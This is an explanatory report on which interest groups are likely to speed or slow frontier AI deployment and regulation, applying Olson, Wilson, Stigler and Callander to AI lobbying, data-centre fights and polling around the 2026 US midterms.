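# Which Coalitions Will Speed or Slow Frontier AI Deployment and Regulation

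## Who has a stake in AI policy, and when groups organise

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments are deciding how far to control it, and people who stand to gain or lose are trying to influence them. Companies lobby, unions bargain, residents vote against data centres, and charities campaign against the dangers they fear from AI. Some observers expect the AI companies to defeat any strict rule, while others expect public opposition to slow the industry down. Still others think the industry will divide, so that some rules pass with part of it in favour. Much of the argument concerns safety-motivated restrictions, which are rules that limit or condition the building or release of AI to prevent severe harm. Such a rule has to pass a legislature and then survive efforts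 to remove it.

### Deployment and regulation

Groups can speed up or slow down both the deployment and the regulation of AI. Deployment means companies building data centres, releasing models and using them at work. Regulation means making rules for AI through state laws, federal rules and preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter.

Deployment and regulation often change separately. A county that refuses a permit for a data centre slows deployment without regulating any model. A state that requires developers to publish their safety plans regulates them, perhaps without delaying any releases. The word "moratorium" obscures this difference because people use it for temporary bans on both data-centre construction and state AI laws. These bans have nearly opposite purposes, since backers of a ban on state AI laws usually want deployment to go faster.

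One group can also take different positions on data centres and AI regulation. Nichols (2026) reported in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that AI companies and labour unions formed a joint group in September 2026 to fight for data centres and work with governments on standards for them. A union in that group can support construction and still want tight limits on AI in its members' workplaces. Elections also affect the two differently. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), so President Trump will face an opposition Congress for the last two years of his term. A preemption bill would have to pass that Congress, but a county zoning board can rule on a data centre without it.

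### The groups and what they have at stake

- Frontier AI companies earn money from new models and lose it to delay, compliance costs and lawsuits.
- Compute owners, the firms that make, own or rent out the chips and data centres on which AI runs, have put large sums into equipment that pays only if it operates.
- Businesses that use AI stand to get work done more cheaply, and answer for it when a system fails.
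- Workers and professions whose tasks AI can do risk wages, jobs and their say over who may practise.
- Construction workers gain employment for as long as the building lasts.
- Opponents of data centres fear higher power bills, noise, and pressure on land and water, and many live close to a proposed site.
- Public-interest groups act for people whom AI systems already in use have harmed.
- Safety advocates, groups whose main aim is to reduce severe harms from advanced AI, including loss of human control, seek a benefit that everyone would share.
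- The general public gets useful tools and carries a small part of every risk.

A list of stakes does not show who will side with whom. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) instead sorts the field by belief and money into six camps: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The Tech Right, for instance, holds that regulation entrenches the biggest firms and helps China, and wants one federal law in place of many state ones. Two people with the same job can belong to different camps, so the camps do not line up with the list above. But stakes are the better starting point for working out which of these people will act at all.

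### Why a shared interest is not enough

The standard account of when groups organise comes from the economist Mancur Olson. Political scientists of his time mostly assumed that people who share an interest will organise to pursue it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that this does not follow, even if every member is rational and would be better off if the group succeeded. Groups seek collective goods, such as a tariff, a tax cut or a safety rule, which benefit every member, including those who did nothing to get them. Each member would therefore rather leave the effort to others. Economists call this free riding, and when it leaves a shared interest unserved, they call the result a collective action problem.

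Olson put the condition for action in a formula. Let V_g be the gain to the whole group from the collective good and C the total cost of obtaining it. Let V_i be the gain to one member, and F_i that member's fraction of the group's gain, so that F_i = V_i / V_g. A member who paid the entire cost alone would come out ahead by V_i − C. That sum is positive when

F_i > C / V_g

The member's share of the gain must be larger than the cost divided by the group's gain. If even one member meets this condition, Olson presumes that the group will get at least some of the good. If none does, members must agree to share the cost or go without.

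A hypothetical safety rule would cost five equal AI firms $2 billion each, or $10 billion in all. Without the rule, their products would do $100 of harm to each of 100 million people, which also comes to $10 billion. Suppose either side can win by spending $100 million on a campaign if the other does nothing, so C / V_g is 0.01 for both. Each firm's share of its side's gain is 0.2, twenty times what the condition requires. A firm could pay for the whole campaign and still finish $1.9 billion ahead, even if the other four contributed nothing. Each citizen's share is one hundred-millionth, so a citizen who paid for the campaign would spend $100 million to avoid $100 of harm.

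If all 100 million people gave $1, the campaign would have its money and each of them would be $99 better off. But if each dollar raises the chance of winning by one in 100 million, a citizen who gives $1 can expect to gain only a hundred-millionth of $100, or a ten-thousandth of a cent, while one of the firms can expect to gain a hundred-millionth of $2 billion, or $20, from the same gift.

A larger harm gives each citizen little more reason to act. At $10,000 a head the public would lose $1 trillion, a hundred times what the rule costs the firms, but a dollar spent by one citizen would still return that citizen only a hundredth of a cent. OpenStax's *Special Interest Politics*, a textbook chapter, gives a similar example, in which a clean-air rule costs ten companies $8 million each and is worth $10 on average to each of 340 million Americans. The benefit is $3.4 billion against a cost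 of $80 million, yet the ten companies are still likely to lobby far harder. Political scientists call stakes like the companies' concentrated (large for each of a few parties) and stakes like the public's diffuse (small for each of many). *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article, applies the same reasoning to technology law. It describes the largest technology firms as ideally placed to obtain the legislation they want because any one voter has so little at stake.

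### Small groups and large ones

Olson sorted groups by whether members can act alone and whether they notice one another's contributions. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to pay for the whole effort, as each of the five firms does. In an "intermediate" group, no member gains that much, but the group is small enough for members to see who is helping, so they may or may not reach a bargain. In a "latent" group, no one notices whether any particular member contributes, and Olson argued that such groups do not act unless their members have some incentive besides the common goal.

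Even small groups lobby less than their members would jointly like. If five firms share a gain equally, each counts only its own fifth when it decides how much to spend. It stops once another dollar of lobbying brings the five together less than $5, although they would jointly profit from every dollar that brings them more than $1. When members differ in size, the largest has the most reason to pay and the rest rely on its spending, which Olson called a tendency for "the 'exploitation' of the great by the small". He quoted an estimate that in almost half of American trade associations, a handful of members paid nearly 50 per cent of the cost.

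The record of his day fitted the theory well. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. A recent example is the American Infrastructure Alliance, whose few founders have much at stake. OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank set it up, and its first aim was to stop states from blocking data centres, according to Cawley (2026), *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*.

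Later figures mostly point the same way. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching text, tabulates 13,776 organised interests from a 2006 directory of Washington representatives. Corporations, trade associations and occupational bodies made up about 52 per cent of them, public-interest groups 4 per cent and unions 1 per cent. But the number of public-interest groups had more than doubled since 1981, which someone applying Olson's theory strictly would not expect. The directory also only counts organisations, which is a poor measure of how often they get their way.

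Olson argued that business is less powerful as a whole than as separate industries. A single industry is usually a small group, while business as a whole is a latent group that has the same difficulty organising as consumers or taxpayers. He observed that particular industries had won tariffs and tax loopholes, but business in general had failed to stop the growth of social-welfare legislation and progressive taxation. If that holds for AI, the companies should do best on technical clauses that few outsiders follow, and worst once an issue becomes national and other organised groups get involved.

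He also noticed that firms behave differently in the market and in politics. Firms competing for customers want fewer rivals, because one seller's gain is another's loss. The same firms welcome every ally when they lobby for a tax cut, because one firm's benefit doesn't reduce another's. AI companies can therefore compete for customers and still lobby together, as long as they want the same rule. When a rule would burden one firm and spare its competitor, they no longer share an interest, and the competitor may even join moral campaigners in backing the rule, an alliance economists call "Baptists and bootleggers".

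### What moves a large group

Olson argued that large groups sometimes act because of selective incentives, which are benefits or penalties that reach only those who do, or do not, contribute. Compulsory union membership is one such penalty. The American Farm Bureau, the largest farm organisation in the United States when Olson wrote, grew through a benefit. From 1914 the federal government shared with the states the cost of "county agents", who taught farmers better methods. Many states would pay for an agent only in counties where farmers had formed an association. Farmers who joined got the technical publications and first call on the agent's time, while those who stayed out came last or got nothing. The associations combined into state bodies, which formed a national one in 1919. Farmers had joined for the advice, and their political weight was a by-product. Most other farm movements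 of the period had equally real grievances but offered no particular benefit to members, and they died within a few years.

Groups with a stake in AI policy differ a good deal in what they can offer their supporters. A professional association can offer its members training, insurance or standing. Safety advocates have a harder time, because protection from a runaway AI system would also cover people who did not donate. Olson names white-collar workers, many of whom now do tasks that AI can do, in his closing list of "forgotten groups", which have common interests but no organisation to look after them.

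Voting partly overcomes this problem. Olson argued that voting takes so little effort that people will vote for a cause to which they would never give money or an evening. A latent group may therefore be weak in committee but strong at the ballot box. In November 2026, by Gage's count, American voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres. *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026) gave a headline figure of 43 to 1. Lobbyists can do little about such votes except try to change voters' minds beforehand.

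### Where Olson's theory falls short

People also join groups because they think it is right. Olson acknowledged this and said his theory was not much use for explaining charities, religious bodies or groups devoted to lost causes. He could have extended it by counting the satisfaction of doing one's duty as a selective incentive, but he declined because a theory that counts every motive as self-interest can never be proved wrong. Much of the opposition to AI is moral. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) collects cases in which people challenged AI systems, and finds that professional associations, unions and employees often object before any harm has occurred because they think a use is improper however well the system performs. One case is the 2021 boycott over Project Nimbus, a Google cloud contract with the Israeli government.

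In a footnote on movements that work for a utopia, Olson observed that if the benefit is incalculably large, even a minute share of it can outweigh a member's cost. The same reasoning applies to safety advocates trying to prevent a catastrophe. In the invented example, a person who values what they stand to lose, perhaps their life, at $10 million gets back only 10 cents for each dollar given. If they also count the lives of a few dozen other people at that rate, the benefit exceeds the dollar. So a small number of people who take the danger seriously and care about strangers may give a great deal while everyone else gives nothing, without anyone acting irrationally.

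The other gap concerns rich donors. A latent group needs no mass of contributors if one wealthy person who cares enough about the outcome pays for the office and staff. The formula can accommodate this, since such a donor is a member whose V_i exceeds C, but it then no longer predicts that diffuse interests will go unrepresented. Money is also not always on the industry's side. By Gage's tally, super PACs in the AI Safety and AI Populist camps spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections, against $27.9 million from those of the Tech Right. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend without limit but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. These figures exclude year-round lobbying, in which companies have the greater advantage.

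### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Olson asked whether one group will organise, while the political scientist James Q. Wilson looked at the opposing sides of a policy fight together. Economists at the time favoured the theory of regulatory capture, in which a regulator or a rule comes to serve the industry it governs. Wilson thought this too simple, and in the late 1970s he sent students to study how agencies actually behaved, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. The resulting 1980 book has nine case studies and a typology. DeLong (1982), reviewing it in *Models of Regulation*, sets out the four types, which depend on whether a policy's costs and benefits are concentrated or diffuse.

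| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's name | Example from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Client politics | Price supports for sugar growers |
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Entrepreneurial politics | Car-safety laws of the 1960s |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Workplace safety rules, with unions against employers |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | The creation of Social Security in 1935 |

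Client politics, in which benefits are concentrated and costs are spread widely, fits Olson's theory. Sugar growers each gain a great deal while shoppers each pay a little more, and the growers benefit from keeping the matter quiet. Entrepreneurial politics spreads the benefits and concentrates the costs, so Olson's theory implies that it should rarely produce a law. Yet Congress passed the car-safety laws over the objections of well-organised business groups, an example that Gustavsson (1980) takes from Wilson in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*. In such cases someone, often a legislator, sees much to gain and little to lose by rousing public anger at an evil, preferably one tied to a named company. That person has little reason to compromise, because compromise weakens the bill's moral appeal.

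In interest-group politics, both sides stay organised, so the outcome resembles a contract that each side keeps trying to renegotiate, in court if necessary. In majoritarian politics, neither side has a strong lobby, and the outcome depends more on ideas about what government should do.

A safety-motivated restriction on frontier AI companies belongs with the car-safety laws, because a few companies pay and everyone is a little safer. Preempting state AI laws without replacing them is more like the sugar case, although state governments also lose power and already lobby in Washington. In a dispute over where to put a data centre, the owner and the neighbours both have a lot at stake. These placements are rough. DeLong relays an objection from the law professor Peter Schuck, who asked how the typology works when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. AI is close to the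 extreme case, since the harms that most worry safety advocates have not happened and companies can only guess what a rule will cost them. People act on the stakes they believe they have, and lobbyists and campaigners spend much of their effort trying to change those beliefs.

*Assessing the Lay of the Land* sorts issues by whether each side has organised, on the reasoning that costs and benefits are partly a product of politics and can be rearranged. Supporters of a rule with diffuse benefits usually lose, so their best move is to find or create an organised group that gains from the rule. Their opponents' best move is delay. The public follows the issue for a while after a disaster, but if a company can get the decision put off for "more study", the public may have lost interest by the time it is made.

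Wilson thought that the politics of adopting a policy differs from that of amending it. In Gustavsson's account, a big new policy comes from a dramatic event, an unusual leader or a slow shift in opinion, and organised groups can rarely bring one about alone. Once the policy exists, most people take it for granted, and later fights over its details depend on who gains and who loses from each change. A scandal could therefore carry a strict AI safety law past the companies' objections, and the law would have some protection once it was in place. But the companies would still have a strong reason to contest every amendment, with $2 billion each at stake in the invented example, while the citizens who had demanded the law would again have only $100 each at stake.

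## The view that AI companies will defeat strict rules

People who expect the AI companies to win usually start from Olson's contrast between a few firms with a great deal at stake and a public whose members each have little. They add that this mismatch grows as the companies get richer, so a rule that could pass this year may be impossible to pass in three years. Their forecast draws on an older theory of why industries are regulated the way they are.

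### Regulation that industries acquire

For much of the twentieth century, most economists believed that governments regulate to correct market failures such as monopoly. The Chicago economist George Stigler came to doubt this after he and Claire Friedland studied electric utilities and found no evidence that regulation had lowered consumers' prices, as Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues recount in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022). In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler proposed that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Readers now associate him with the phrase "regulatory capture", though he never used it, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in their chapter on the article.

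Stigler argued that an industry could benefit in four ways from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. The state can give the industry cash, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes (such as margarine, for butter producers) or fix prices. He thought every industry with enough political power would try to control entry, because a cash subsidy soon attracts new firms that take a share of it. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

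He tested the idea on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railways. Across 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (trucks threatened long hauls less) and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railways were evidently one influence among several, since farmers favored looser limits and road quality also mattered.

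Stigler's rule also describes how regulation is run better than how it is created. The economist Sam Peltzman, writing in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, notes that the affected industries fought the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s, and often lost. Once a regulator existed, the same industries usually had a prominent part in what it did. For AI, this means supporters of a strict rule have to beat the companies twice, in the legislature and again when officials write and enforce the details.

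### The race between lawmakers and the industry

Stigler took existing industries as given, but Callander (2024), in *Regulating AI*, asks what happens while an industry is still growing.

Lawmakers facing a new technology do not know which harms it will cause. If laboratories could reveal them, a government could hold the industry back until the research was done. Callander thinks that most effects on society appear only when people use the technology, so lawmakers learn as the industry grows. But growth also brings political strength. Politicians respond to whoever can deliver votes, and an industry's capacity to do that has four sources:

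- numbers, meaning how many voters work in the industry and its supply chain;
- message, meaning how much sympathy the public has for it;
- money;
- coverage, meaning whether its voters live where the electoral system makes them count.

As the industry gains on these measures, it can stop lawmakers from changing the rules, so lawmakers become less able to act on what they know even as they learn more.

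Callander puts this in words, but it comes down to two dates. Let K be the date by which lawmakers know enough to write a good rule, and P the date by which the industry can block it. A well-informed strict rule is possible only if

K < P

If the harms become clear in five years but the industry becomes politically unbeatable in three, lawmakers miss their chance by two years. Slowing the industry to half speed does not help if learning about the harms and gaining political power both depend on growth, because the harms then become clear in ten years and the industry becomes unbeatable in six. Lawmakers need a measure that moves one date without moving the other. Testing models for dangerous abilities before release is an attempt to identify the harms sooner, without waiting for people to get hurt.

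The model predicts that an early rule can pass but may target the wrong thing, and that the industry will block or rewrite a later, better-targeted rule. Callander also expects that the first firms to succeed in the market will be the first to gain political influence, which they can use to lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. Later firms then copy that approach to avoid a political fight they would lose. If one of them had a safer design, it might never reach the market.

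He cites cryptocurrency as a warning, because its largest firms used their enormous market valuations to make the biggest political contributions of the 2024 American elections. To avoid a repeat with AI, he suggests two ways of pushing P back. Legislators could give authority to an independent agency, preferably a new one, before the industry becomes strong, since a minority in the US Senate can usually block a bill to take that authority away. Or they could keep the sources of political power in separate firms, so that the part of the industry with the most money is not also the part with many jobs and a popular message. This separation would also give lawmakers more information, because the firms would lobby against each other.

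Callander doesn't estimate either date, and his four sources of power need not rise together. AI companies have plenty of money, but local votes on data centres suggest their message is doing badly, and their staff live in a small number of places. A forecast based on money alone would exaggerate their strength.

### The cost of acting early

*Law Proofing the Future* argues against regulating now, which is the obvious response if the industry is getting stronger. Legislators who act early have to guess how a technology will develop and write rules before it is clear what the rules need to address. Their mistakes then last, because American agencies must go through so many procedures to change a rule that they often avoid doing so and rely on informal guidance instead. Early rules can also lock in an immature design and favour companies that already have lawyers to deal with them. The article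 recommends relying mainly on general law, such as fraud, contract and compensation for injury, which courts can apply to any technology.

Callander agrees with *Law Proofing the Future* that large companies will bend technology rules to their own ends, but draws the opposite conclusion. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that when government waits, general law stays in charge, and general law is harder for one industry to bend, whereas in Callander's model waiting gives the industry a veto. Whether government should wait depends largely on the harm. Courts can compensate the victims of a defective product and deter the next one, but compensation is a poor remedy for harm that is irreversible or too severe for the company ever to pay for. The case for acting before all the facts are in is stronger for harms of that kind.

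Legislators can reduce the drawbacks of acting early by first choosing who will make the rules and deciding what the rules are later. An agency with the power to demand information and set requirements does not need to know in its first year which requirements are right, but it does become a target for the companies.

### How the companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, studied how that influence works in practice. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks in the United States, Britain and the EU. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewers showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. They counted a policy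 as "capture" only if it went against the public interest and resulted from industry influence, so lobbying alone would not qualify.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer attention to some risks and away from others, and offer their voluntary policies as a model for law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings; trade associations that present one position as the industry's |
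| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund research centres and supply computing power that universities lack |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of models and training data, and publicise good uses |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers and like to be close to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, and favours such as speaking invitations |

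Several of these channels work because the companies know more than the government does. A former congressional staffer told the interviewers that companies like to fight in the technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Industry had also hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, and accounted for 77 per cent of the AI meetings that senior European Commission members registered that year. These figures do not show whether such access changes decisions, a question that the research on lobbying addresses.

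Each count is the number of interviews in which an expert called a channel important, so the ranking reflects what experts notice. The sample was small and not random. The interviews took place before the industry's AI super PACs existed, which probably explains why donations rank so low. Most experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence they had.

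They feared weak regulation or none. This differs from the usual accusation, which follows Stigler, that leading AI firms want heavy rules to shut out small rivals. Only three interviewees raised the use of AI policy against competitors, and one of them said that such barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise finds that technology firms have seldom lobbied for protection against competition in recent decades. Companies sometimes ask for regulation, but Wei and colleagues note that many are much less supportive in private. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, gives the example of OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that regulation was essential. Fifteen months later, the company was lobbying against SB 1047,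 a California bill that would have required the largest developers to document and review the safety of their most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

A larger and more recent count comes from *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), which lists 27 mechanisms and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Besides lobbying and publicity, the researchers often found companies ignoring existing law or interpreting it in a self-serving way, in areas such as privacy and copyright. The totals depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in 3 per cent of the 75 they sampled systematically from Reuters. Two people labelled every article, and before discussing their differences they had chosen identical mechanisms for only 21. The study is good evidence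 that companies use many methods at once, but weak evidence of how often those methods succeed, because the researchers do not claim that any of them changed a policy.

### Costs that show up in company accounts

Companies can also see what a rule costs them, but the people it protects rarely notice the benefit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, illustrates this with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. One study it cites found that the law reduced technology firms' profits by about 2.1 per cent. Another found that EU firms stored 26 per cent less data than comparable American firms. None of the studies measured the gain in privacy, because no firm's accounts record it. Companies therefore lobby against the costs of such rules, and hardly anyone lobbies for the benefits.

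A developer can estimate what it would cost if a rule against severe AI harms delayed a release. But if the rule works, the harms don't happen, and no one can identify the people it saved.

The privacy law is an awkward example for the forecast, though, because the EU adopted it. Unmeasured benefits put a rule at a disadvantage but do not guarantee its defeat. The law's total cost was also modest. It raised firms' production costs by between 0.1 and 0.6 per cent, according to the study that found the fall in data storage. Small firms bore more than their share of that cost, so the largest companies had less reason to fight the law.

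### The appeal to competition with China

Companies that oppose a safety rule do better to argue that it would help China overtake the United States than that it would reduce their profits. The profit argument is unlikely to move many legislators. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies regularly tell policymakers that the country must avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an "AI arms race". In the news articles that Birhane and colleagues studied, appeals to the national interest, including the fear of falling behind, were the third most common justification for treating the industry leniently, after the claims that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape.

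In Callander's terms, the argument improves the industry's message without requiring the public to like the companies. It presents a burden on a few firms as harm to the whole country, so a legislator who votes with the industry can give a public reason for it. It also attracts officials concerned with defence, who have no stake in any firm's profits. It is hard to refute because nobody can observe how the competition would have gone under a different law.

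Companies can use the argument about national security and competition with China against almost any restriction. The AI Now Institute reported in 2025 that Google planned to argue in its antitrust case that a break-up would harm national security. Democrats and Republicans have both taken up parts of the argument. In October 2024 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called for investment in AI to strengthen the country's position against China, and President Trump has since argued that regulation could cause the country to lose the AI race.

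The argument about competition with China serves AI companies' interests, but it can still be right. If a rule held American developers back by a year and Chinese developers ignored it, the United States would be worse off, possibly in safety as well as power. The argument's strength depends on the rule. Publishing a safety plan takes a developer little time, whereas a long halt in training could set it back considerably. Lobbyists benefit when legislators treat both as the same threat. The argument can also hurt chipmakers, because people who take the rivalry seriously often want limits on chip exports, which reduce chipmakers' sales.

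### Wealth also makes enemies

The main objection to the forecast is that opposition to an industry grows as the industry does. Callander follows the industry's rising power but leaves out the groups that its growth provokes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists teachers, health care, financial services, lawyers and media companies among the established interests that AI threatens, and warns that they too could sway a regulator. Many of these groups are already organised and have members in every electoral district. Cryptocurrency firms never threatened so many people's work, so their success in 2024 may be a poor guide to the prospects of AI companies. Larger companies are also easier for politicians to campaign against.

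A strong lobby can also lose its influence quickly. In 1970 and 1971 Peltzman worked in the White House on a plan to open road and rail freight to more competition. The truckers and their union, who profited from the existing rules, lobbied hard, while the railways and their customers, who stood to gain from the change, did not. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the officials that most of the 435 representatives had some truckers and a union branch in their districts, and the plan died. In 1975 Ford, now president, asked for a bill within 18 months, and within five years everything on the 1971 agenda had become law. The truckers and their union were still present in those districts, but inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the collapse of the largest railway was costing Congress billions. Peltzman concludes that the status quo is very hard to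 change until it becomes too costly to keep, and that major change can then come whether or not the industry wants it, though the industry will still help to shape what follows.

Even if the AI companies lost the fight over strict rules, AI would not necessarily become safer. Lawyers and teachers who won influence over an AI regulator would probably ask it to protect their professions, and a rule that reserved legal advice for lawyers would not stop a model from helping someone make a weapon.

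### What would count against the forecast

Holders of this view can explain almost any result. If a strict bill fails, they can say the companies defeated it, and if a mild one passes, they can say the companies got the law they wanted. Stigler even held that his theory covered the exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. A fair test needs a definition of "strict" that is fixed in advance. One possible definition is a rule that makes the leading companies do something costly that they were not already doing. This excludes laws that only write down current practice. The former staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought large firms might welcome such laws as a way to burden their competitors.

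The clearest evidence against the forecast would be a strict rule in this sense that passed despite united opposition from the leading companies. The evidence would be stronger if the industry had grown since a similar bill failed, because under Callander's model the second attempt should be harder. SB 1047 can serve as the earlier bill in that comparison. The new rule would also have to keep its force for several years while officials wrote guidance and legislators considered amendments, because Peltzman expects industry to recover its influence at this stage. Local defeats for data centres are weaker evidence because they do not regulate models.

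## The view that public opposition will slow AI

People who expect public opposition to slow AI accept that a single citizen has almost no reason to campaign against an AI company. But they argue that if a politician takes up the cause, citizens only have to vote, and that candidates have good reason to run against an unpopular industry led by famous billionaires.

### Politicians as leaders

Unlike the members of Olson's latent groups, a candidate stands to gain a lot personally, because the winner gets a Senate seat or the governor's office. So the candidate raises money, buys advertisements and explains the issue, and voters who agree get all of this free. Wilson's entrepreneurial politics depends on this kind of leader.

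In 2025, President Trump's tax and spending bill included a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but Congress dropped it at the last minute. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) credits an unlikely coalition that included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who called the measure a giveaway to Silicon Valley. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) reports that in 2026 Democratic groups ran advertisements against House Republicans who had voted for the moratorium, and that challengers unseated Republicans in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. State governments had their own reasons to fight the moratorium, so public opposition was not solely responsible for its defeat. But legislators have now seen opponents campaign against members who cast such a vote.

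Data centres gave politicians a target that voters could do something about. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) explains that companies largely control how they release AI products, but data centres need local permits, so people uneasy about AI in general can express that unease by opposing a building. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling the incumbent, Jon Husted, the "face of data centers" for supporting tax breaks for them. Mansoor's *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (2026) reports that Democrats who promised moratoriums on data-centre construction won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

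Such campaigns can change policy before an election. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, endorsed an audit of data-centre development while under attack from the Democrat who later beat him. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had generally supported data centres but signed an order restricting them after his Republican opponent called him too favourable to technology firms. In polling by the Rainey Center, a think tank, voters trusted the two parties equally on data centres, at 38 per cent each, so either party could lose votes by leaving the issue to the other.

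Politicians do not always take up a popular cause, though. Futurism (2026) reported in June, citing the *Financial Times*, that Democratic strategists were telling candidates not to antagonise pro-AI groups, which had more than $300 million to spend, even though regulation was popular. A candidate will take up a cause with broad but diffuse support only if the votes it brings seem worth more than the money it costs.

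### The view in its holders' words

After the November elections, many Democrats thought the votes of people opposed to AI were worth more. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, head of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the outcome an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Brad Carson, co-founder of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Curi, "What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake". Casar will have some means of acting on his view. *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* (Birenbaum 2026) reports that he will again lead the caucus, which has more than 100 members, and will meet the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, every week.

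The technology journalist Casey Newton wrote in *The AI backlash needs a plan* (2026) that Democrats had won "a strong mandate *against* something", meaning data centres, billionaires buying elections, and an industry that keeps promising to take people's jobs "and also maybe kill you". Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks Congress has little time to use this mandate because most industry leaders expect hugely powerful systems within two years.

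### What Americans think of AI

Polls support the claim that the industry is unpopular. In a September 2025 Pew survey, about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, according to Built In's *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America’s Next Political Fault Line*. According to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, only 26 per cent of voters had a positive view of AI by March 2026, and Democrats were hardly more worried than Republicans.

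Support for regulation is also broad. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 per cent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. In a Navigator Research poll that December, support for more regulation exceeded opposition by 48 points. These questions concern regulation in general, which people can support without considering the drawbacks of any particular rule.

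Voters have firmer views about local data centres, and their opposition has grown quickly. In Annenberg centre polls, it rose from 49 per cent early in 2026 to 61 per cent in the summer, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Polls from the same pollster are safer to compare than polls from different ones, because the wording of questions matters a great deal. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centres nationally, but 52 per cent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 per cent in their own town.

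On election day, 76 per cent of voters in both the NBC and CBS exit polls opposed a data centre in their community. In the CBS poll, 87 per cent of Democrats, 78 per cent of independents and 62 per cent of Republicans were opposed. About three-quarters of voters were also opposed in the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

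These voters also seem to resist the industry's argument about competition with China. In the Rainey Center's polling, 48 per cent wanted the country to put local concerns about electricity and water first even if companies built more data centres overseas, and 28 per cent wanted to make it easier to build them at home.

### Why support without salience is weak

Voters can dislike AI and still vote on other issues. Political scientists call the weight an issue carries in votes its salience, and AI scores much lower on this measure. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) set out the main figures just before the elections in *Was this the AI election?*, an issue of the AI-policy newsletter *Transformer*. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and Lundry add others.

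| Poll in 2026 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena, October | The most important issue for your vote, with a free choice of answer | AI or data centres: under 0.5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | AI: 3% |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | AI data centres: 3% |
| TrueDot, 29 October, 1,952 registered voters | The most important issue in your vote | Data centres: 3%, 14th of 15 |
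| AP Voter Poll, at the election | How important AI data centres were to your vote | "Crucial": about 25% |
| NBC exit poll, 3 November | How far AI and data centres affected your vote for Congress | "Crucial" 23%, "major factor" 33% |

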